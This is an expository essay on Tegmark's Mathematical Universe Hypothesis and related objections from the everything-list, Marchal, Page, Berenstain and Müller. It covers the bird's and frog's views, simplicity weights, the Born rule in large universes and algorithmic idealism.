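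A process that was random even in the bird's complete description would contradict the MUH, but it is hard to see how an experiment could reveal one. A frog would see the same bits whether chance had selected them or every string of bits occurred somewhere. *Shut up and calculate* (Tegmark, 2007), a popular version of the paper, proposes a different way to refute the hypothesis. Physicists would calculate what a typical observer in the multiverse would measure for some quantity, such as the density of dark energy. If the value we measure were highly atypical, that would rule out the multiverse and therefore the MUH. Tegmark reports that the multiverse has passed the first such tests, which used dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos, but in the longer paper he admits that the tests relied on questionable assumptions.

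Tegmark also uses this kind of reasoning to rule out a particular structure, the set of all solutions to the equations of classical fields in infinite flat spacetime. Most of these solutions are disordered. Most observers in them would be disembodied brains that had come together by chance, complete with memories, and were about to disintegrate. We do not disintegrate, so he concludes that we do not live in this structure. Here an outside description lets him predict what observers will see, but only if "most" has a definite meaning. He concedes in a footnote that nobody had rigorously defined it for the infinite volumes that inflation produces.

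### Why a short description implies a multiverse

If randomness is an observer's ignorance of their place, there must be other places where they could have been. Tegmark supports this with an argument about complexity. He measures a thing's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A whole set can be far simpler than one of its members. A very short program can print every string of 1,000 bits by counting upwards in binary. Printing one typical string takes a program of about 1,000 bits, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and they can produce fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings. Tegmark makes the same point about general relativity. Einstein's equations specify the set of all their solutions very briefly, whereas specifying a typical single solution requires a vast amount of data about the state of the world at some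 moment.

If the structure contained nothing but our observable universe, a complete description of it would also be a complete description of our universe, so it could not be shorter than the shortest description of our universe. If the bird's description is shorter than the frog's, the structure must therefore contain more than the frog's universe, and the extra bits in the frog's description specify which part of the structure the frog is in. In the popular version, Tegmark compares these bits to a "multiversal telephone number". He estimates that the frog's description takes perhaps 10^100 bits, enough to give the position of every star and grain of sand. Any theory of everything that takes fewer bits must then describe a multiverse. On his figures, about 1,000 bits might be enough for Level I, including 32 numerical constants, and about 100 for Level II. Level IV needs none, because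 it includes every structure and so leaves nothing to specify.

This conclusion may be less dramatic than it sounds, because a Level I multiverse would satisfy it. The argument also requires that the frog's description cannot be made much shorter. A very short formula generates the intricate Mandelbrot set, and Tegmark accepts that one could also generate everything we observe. He thinks this unlikely because inflation predicts that the density variations from which galaxies grew follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and he says such data are incompressible.

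In a letter to Tegmark of 26 April 2007, copied to the everything-list, Schmidhuber pointed out that one can compress Gaussian data by giving shorter codes to values near the average than to rare ones. This barely weakens the argument, because it saves only a fraction of the 10^100 bits. More seriously, he asked whether these variations might have a hidden pattern, as he had suggested for neutron decay. The second million bits of π, for example, look random even though a short program can compute them. If a short program generated everything we observe, the frog's description would also be short, and the argument would no longer give a reason to believe in other universes.

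### Computable structures and the choice of notation

The complexity argument works best for structures that have finite descriptions. Tegmark therefore explores a further assumption, the Computable Universe Hypothesis, that computable functions define the structure we live in. Each relation must have a program that takes the elements as input and halts with an answer after finitely many steps. For example, a program can always determine whether one whole number is larger than another, but a program that searches for two primes larger than some number n that differ by 2 will run forever if there are none.

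The hypothesis excludes relations that no finite calculation can settle, which Tegmark suspects are not properly defined at all. This is a serious restriction, because virtually every successful theory in physics uses real numbers. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, so a program cannot take it as input. Tegmark replies that nobody has measured anything to more than about 15 significant digits, and that a continuous world may be an approximation to a discrete one. He also admits that the hypothesis may sound like a surrender, since it gives some structures a privileged status, which he had argued against in 1998. He guesses that the other structures were an illusion. Schmidhuber thought the hypothesis excluded too much. A program that never halts can still produce a description in which every digit eventually stops changing, and he saw no reason to exclude universes with such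 descriptions.

Because the structures have finite descriptions, Tegmark can suggest weights for them. A structure whose description has n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, as in Standish's scheme for bit strings. Tegmark's major concern is that n depends on how one writes a structure as a string, and he knows of no obvious choice. His appendix includes the example of Boolean algebra, the mathematics of true and false. On one way of counting, it takes 72 bits if one lists eight of its relations separately, but 16 if one lists only "not both", from which all the others follow. The weights differ by a factor of 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Tegmark would count only the shortest version, but which version is shortest can itself depend on the notation.

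Schmidhuber called this concern misleading. He wrote that different but equivalent computers, programming languages or systems of axioms give the same weights except for a constant factor, which does not depend on the thing being weighed. This is because any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator. If the translator takes c bits, no description grows by more than c bits, and no weight falls by more than a factor of about 2ᶜ. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from such weights, uses the same result to justify choosing one universal computer as a reference.

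A bounded factor can still be large. If a description is 10 bits longer in one notation than in another, its weight changes by a factor of 1,024. Suppose two structures fit everything observed so far but predict different results for the next measurement. In one notation both take 100 bits, so each prediction has a probability of 50%. In another, the first still takes 100 bits but the second takes 110, so the first prediction has a probability of 99.9%. Both notations satisfy Schmidhuber's theorem, yet a physicist would not know which result to expect. If one structure became 10 bits shorter and the other 10 bits longer, the odds would change by a factor of about a million.

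Schmidhuber's reply works better when the descriptions differ in length by far more than the length of the translator. In any notation with a short translator, laws that take a million bits to describe will have much less weight than laws that take a thousand. This is a reason to expect simple laws in general, but it does not give definite probabilities, and a translator between two notations can be arbitrarily long.

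In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to determine whether one notation is more natural than the rest by letting universal computers emulate one another at random, on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard to emulate. He proved that the process has no stable distribution over the set of all computers, and he thinks the reason it fails suggests that every other attempt must fail too. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists the choice of computer among the field's outstanding problems and shows that it is equivalent to the choice of encoding, which is what worried Tegmark.

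The problem came up again in a debate about God. In *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, a blog post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as audio in March 2025, Scott Alexander used simplicity weights to explain why people can understand the laws of physics. If you are a random draw from all possible conscious beings, weighted by simplicity, you should expect to live in a universe with short rules. He acknowledged that there seems to be no way to decide which programming language to measure simplicity in. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, he imagined a language that represents the entire Harry Potter universe by the single bit 1, which would give that universe a weight of one half if weights are 2⁻ⁿ. Alexander found such a language ridiculous but could not say exactly why. One would like to penalise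 it for its complicated compiler, but measuring the compiler's complexity requires yet another language.

Another blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, objected that favouring simple universes is an ad hoc addition to Tegmark's theory. Alexander replied that any theory with infinitely many observers needs unequal weights, because otherwise you might have an even chance of being the tallest person in your world. But unequal weights need not favour simple universes. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 even if the complicated universes are listed first.

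## Does the outside view fix what an observer sees? Objections from 2007 to 2026

Tegmark's two views would be open to challenge even if everyone agreed on how to weigh structures. Members of the everything-list had been dividing up viewpoints differently for years, and some thought the contrast between bird and frog left out a problem that no choice of weights could solve.

### First person, first person plural and third person

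In January 2006, Russell Standish explained the list's two terms for the frog's view to another member, Benjamin Udell. The first person plural covers whatever two or more observers would agree on, such as the position of a needle on a dial. The first person covers what only one observer can know. Standish's example was consciousness, since he knew that he was conscious but could only assume that Udell was.

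He also counted quantum immortality as strictly first-person. Udell doubted this, because if someone kept escaping death against all odds, the people around her would agree that she was alive. But they would agree only in the few branches where she had escaped. In most branches they would know she had died, so they could not share her expectation of surviving.

The first person plural is close to what Tegmark called the consensus view a year later. The third person differs more from Tegmark's bird's-eye view. Standish identified the third person with the bird's-eye view of the quantum many worlds, Tegmark's Level III, because he had argued that every observer must live in such a structure. He saw little point in a view of Level IV, since his collection of all bit strings contains no information. He also considered "viewpoint" a loose term for the third person, since observers are always inside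 the many worlds.

### Marchal's two cities

Standish credited part of this vocabulary to Bruno Marchal, who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject. When Max Tegmark announced his new paper in April 2007, Marchal replied that the frog and the bird left the mind-body problem "under the rug". In his view, Tegmark was assuming without argument that each mind belongs to one particular structure. Marchal's case against this starts from a thought experiment about duplication:

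1. Assume that a mind can run as a computation. At some level of detail, any computer that carried out the right steps would have your experiences.
2. A machine scans you, destroys the original and builds one copy in Washington and another in Moscow. Given the assumption, both copies have your mind and remember entering the machine.
3. A witness who knows the whole procedure can describe the result in advance with no uncertainty. There will be one copy in each city.
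4. Each copy looks around and sees a single city. If you had predicted "Washington", the copy in Moscow would find that you were wrong. If you had predicted that you would see both cities, both copies would find that you were wrong.

The outside description lists both copies, but you could not have used it to predict which city you would see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. In Tenneson's thread *Discussion of the MUH* (2008), he said he knew of no simpler explanation of how chance can appear in a world that is deterministic as a whole. If every copy repeats the procedure many times, most of their diaries look like records of coin tosses, as in Everett's branches.

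Some people insist that they would be in both cities. This is correct as a description from outside, but neither copy sees both cities.

Tegmark could accept all of this, since he had made the same point about distant copies in an infinite space. Marchal went further in a message to Tegmark and Schmidhuber on 30 April 2007, saying that a continuum of computations passes through your present state and that you cannot know which ones support you. A mind therefore corresponds to infinitely many worlds, and it is no longer clear what it means to say that the mind belongs to a single one. The physics an observer sees has to come from a sum over all these histories.

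Tegmark's 1998 rule also adds up every location that fits what an observer has perceived, so it could give the same probabilities as Marchal's sum if both used the same weights. But Tegmark assumes that the observer has one location and doesn't know which it is. Marchal denies that she has a single location, so he has to derive the laws from his sum and cannot take those of any one structure for granted.

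He also thought the argument refuted the idea of a computable universe. If the universe is computable, then so are the minds in it. If minds are computable, then physics is a sum over a continuum of histories, which need not be computable. This is a problem for Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis, but the argument would give a contradiction only if it showed that the sum is not computable.

Marchal acknowledged two further gaps. The sum seems to predict too much, including disorderly events that the list called white rabbits. If these remained after he had done the mathematics, they would refute his premise. He also relied on a separate argument, the "movie graph", to show that the computations need no physical computer. Standish had found a problem with that argument years earlier, and in 2008 Marchal was still not entirely satisfied with his reasoning.

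### What it is like to be a frog

Colin Hales welcomed Tegmark's paper in the 2007 thread but thought the image of a bird was misleading. He argued that nobody has an objective view of the structure. Scientists learn about it by making observations as frogs, so the same evidence supports both the bird's and the frog's descriptions. He also complained that the paper doesn't explain why being a frog should feel like anything. He considered this a gap in a theory of everything, but asked Tegmark only to recognise it for now. Another member, Marc Geddes, accepted that the universe is mathematical but suggested giving up Tegmark's assumption of complete objectivity, so that the final theory would have to include conscious experience.

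On 7 May, Tegmark thanked everyone and said he hoped to respond when his teaching ended. The thread stopped two days later without an answer. The paper contains a partial answer, since Tegmark expects physicists to derive only the consensus view. On this account, they don't have to derive what Hales was asking for.

This division of labour is reasonable for lengths or masses, which different observers agree on. It works less well for Tegmark's proposed tests, because they depend on what a typical observer would measure. Two physicists who disagreed about which parts of a structure count as observers could predict different values.

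### Page and the Born rule

In quantum theory, the Born rule turns a wave function into probabilities. Each possible result corresponds to a projection operator, which works like a yes-or-no question about the quantum state, and the rule gives the probability of a "yes". In a single laboratory the possible results exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 1.

In *The Born Rule Dies* (2009), the physicist Don Page used Tegmark's terms to argue that the Born rule works for birds but not for frogs. A large enough universe contains exact copies of the observer and her laboratory. Different copies can get different results, so the results no longer exclude one another. Page wrote in *Born Again* (2009) that the rule works when one knows where the observer is, but an observer with copies does not know which region she is in.

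Suppose two copies of an observer each toss a fair coin. The four possible outcomes each have a probability of 1/4, and three of them include a head, so the probability that at least one copy sees heads is 3/4. The probability that at least one copy sees tails is also 3/4. Both are correct from the bird's view, but they add up to 3/2, so they cannot be the probabilities of what one frog will see.

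Dividing both 3/4 probabilities by their sum, 3/2, gives the expected 1/2 only because the coin is fair. If each of the two coins has a 90% chance of landing heads, the probability of at least one head is 0.99 and that of at least one tail is 0.19. Dividing by their sum then gives heads a probability of about 0.84. With 100 copies, both results are almost certain to occur somewhere, so the same calculation gives heads a probability of about 0.50.

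Page proves that no other choice of yes-or-no questions solves the problem. He considers two copies, each of whom sees result 1 or result 2, and sets three requirements. If both copies see 1, a frog's probability of seeing 1 should be 1. If both see 2, it should be 0. If one copy sees each result, it should be 1/2, whichever copy sees which. The last requirement covers the arrangements 12 and 21 and every superposition of them. But a projection operator that meets the first two requirements, and leaves some chance of each result in the mixed case, gives a certain "yes" for one of those superpositions, so it assigns result 1 a probability of 1 even though one of the copies definitely sees 2.

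One could avoid this by choosing the operators after learning the state, but Page objects that doing so would allow any probabilities at all. One could also give all the weight to a particular location, such as the most central one, but he finds that choice very unnatural.

He notes that the difficulty isn't specific to quantum theory. In a classical universe where two copies of an observer make different observations, the bird knows that both occur and gives each a probability of 1, whereas the frogs need probabilities below 1. He suggests that people overlooked this because complicated objects are usually unique in the part of the universe we can see, where probably no two snowflakes are identical.

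Page's remedy is to replace the projection operators with other "observation operators". The quantum state does not determine these operators, so a complete theory must specify them separately. To compare some possible rules, he imagined an equal superposition of today's observable universe and what it may become in the extremely distant future. Today's part has about 10^10 human brains in 10^84 brain-sized regions. The future part has no humans, but it is so vast that enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains form in it by chance. These are the short-lived disembodied brains that Tegmark had used in 2007 to rule out a structure.

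| Weight of an observation | Probability that an observation is an ordinary human one |
|---|---|
| Probability that it occurs somewhere | 1/2 |
| Expected number of times it occurs | Practically 0 |
| Average fraction of all regions in which it occurs | Practically 1 |
| Average share of all observations | 1/2 |

The quantum state is the same in every row. Page prefers the fraction of regions because Boltzmann brains are very thinly spread, so that rule makes observations like ours likely. This is a sensible way to choose between rules, but it relies on what frogs have observed, and nothing in the bird's description of the state gives a reason to choose that row.

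James Hartle and Mark Srednicki replied in *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) that the Born rule is "alive, well, and essential" for third-person probabilities, which concern what the universe contains. They agreed with Page that the quantum state alone does not specify first-person probabilities. Their scheme therefore requires a "xerographic distribution", which gives, for each copy of us, the probability that we are that copy. If we assume that we are typical of all observers, the result appears to match the last row of the table. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the Born rule fails or only needs a supplement.

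The following year, Page (2010) made the milder claim in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*. In *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014), he again wrote of the rule's death, and he now called the replacements "awareness operators", which give the probabilities of observations or sentient experiences. A physicist could use them to calculate how likely an experience is, but not to explain why there is any experience at all, which was Hales's question.

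### Is either view privileged?

The philosopher Nora Berenstain argues in *Privileged-Perspective Realism in the Quantum Multiverse* that the bird's view is more fundamental than the frog's. One might conclude the reverse if the bird's description does not determine what to expect. Berenstain rejects the idea that reality includes facts that hold only from one special standpoint. Presentists, for example, think it is part of reality itself that certain events are happening now.

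Berenstain uses four principles that the philosopher Kit Fine set out for the case of time:

- Reality includes facts about what is past, present or future.
- No time is privileged.
- What reality consists of is not relative to a standpoint.
- Reality contains no contradictions.

Any three of these are consistent, but all four are not. Presentists give up the equality of times, while Berenstain's own side gives up the facts about what is happening now and holds that a statement with a date and a place leaves nothing out.

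Berenstain's main objection to presentism is that it is arbitrary. In special relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now, and nothing in the theory favours one observer's answer over another's. A presentist who wants a single true present can therefore only choose their own. Berenstain adds that Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein each removed humans from a supposedly special position, and that people evolved intuitions about medium-sized objects, not quantum states. She concludes that the bird's view has metaphysical priority, though the frog's view is useful for navigating the world.

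Berenstain extends the argument to the Copenhagen interpretation, which she says treats the results in our branch as the only real ones. The parallel is imperfect because a presentist singles out one of many times that physics describes, while a supporter of Copenhagen doesn't think there are other branches. Berenstain allows such a supporter to treat the branches as theoretical constructs. Her case then depends more on scientific realism, the view that the mathematics of a successful theory describes something real.

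Berenstain also discusses an objection to Everett by David Albert and Barry Loewer, who asked which of the physical observers after a measurement has the original observer's mind. She replies that the question makes sense only within a branch, and that there is no further fact to discover. Even if she is right, that would not help someone about to enter Marchal's machine decide what to expect. For quantum measurements, she cites Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens, who derive the Born rule from how a rational observer should divide her confidence between branches before she sees the result. Their derivation requires assumptions about rationality as well as the wave function. One can therefore agree with Berenstain about what is real and still need an extra rule for what to expect.

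Fine's principles also allow someone to accept the facts of every frog's perspective, privilege none of them, and deny that reality is the same from all standpoints. Her charge of arbitrariness does not apply to this position.

### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller takes roughly this approach. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) begins with a story set in 2048 about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and run it in a simulated world. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, replies that this is a non-question, because she already knows everything that will happen: her body will die and a computer will run the simulation. Asking the simulated person afterwards would not help, since she would say "yes" either way.

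Müller thinks it absurd that nothing can be said about what the patient should expect. He uses the name Restriction A for the general problem that physical theories do not always give joint predictions for what all observers will see. He treats this as a defect to repair when there is a single observer, as here, but when there are several he accepts it as a sign that they need not always share one world.

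His repair has two postulates. The first is that everything about an observer at a given moment depends on her "self state", an abstract pattern of information, and that she is not located in any one of the places where that pattern occurs. The second is that her next self state follows at random from her present one, with probabilities given by a universal method of induction, which extrapolates regularities in whatever data it receives. In the list's terms, the second postulate is a relative rule, like the RSSA.

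Müller's simplest version, the bit model, represents self states as finite strings of 0s and 1s that grow by one bit at a time. **M**(b|x) is the probability that the bit b follows the string x under a version of the universal distribution, which Dai had also used. A known theorem shows that this is a good way to predict. If a computable process μ generates the bits, then with probability 1

|**M**(b|x) − μ(b|x)| → 0

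as x grows longer. After a long run of ones, for instance, **M** gives a very low probability to a zero. It follows that an observer whose bits obey **M** will see what physics predicts in ordinary situations, provided that the laws of physics are computable.

Müller also proved a kind of converse. Suppose that the bits follow **M** and that no external world generates them. Then for every computable process μ, the same convergence occurs with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This minimum is higher for simpler processes, and for a process with a 20-bit program it is about one in a million. If this convergence occurs, the observer can treat her experiences as if they came from a larger computation that started in a simple state and developed according to simple probabilistic laws. Müller identifies this computation with her external world.

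Other people can share the world too. If a friend's self state contains enough data to infer the world's laws by induction, his own probabilities come to match those an outside observer would calculate for him. Boltzmann brains are an exception. Müller argues that an observer should expect her ordinary surroundings to continue however many Boltzmann brains there are, because induction extrapolates the regularities in her memory. Page's rules, by contrast, all depend on where or how often observations occur.

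This approach has strange consequences because it makes an observer's next experience depend only on her self state. If someone running a simulated world places a giant pink rabbit beside an inhabitant's house, the figure on the screen will react to it, but the inhabitant will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit.

The choice of universal computer was a problem for Tegmark's weights. The bit model handles it by counting as predictions only results that hold for every choice. It therefore gives long-run results but generally no definite probability for the next observation. The model also keeps some of the outside view, because the self states and the rules for moving between them are mathematics that a bird could describe, but that description now includes the probabilities from the start.

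Müller's theory implies that the laws of physics should be simple and probabilistic, but he does not derive their specific form from it. In his talk *Algorithmic idealism*, he excludes the hard problem of consciousness and questions about qualia, such as whether two people experience red the same way, so he does not answer Hales either. Because strings in the bit model only grow, an observer never forgets anything. Müller calls this the erasure problem and is working on a version that allows forgetting. Until he has one, the theory has no concrete implications for what anyone should expect at death.
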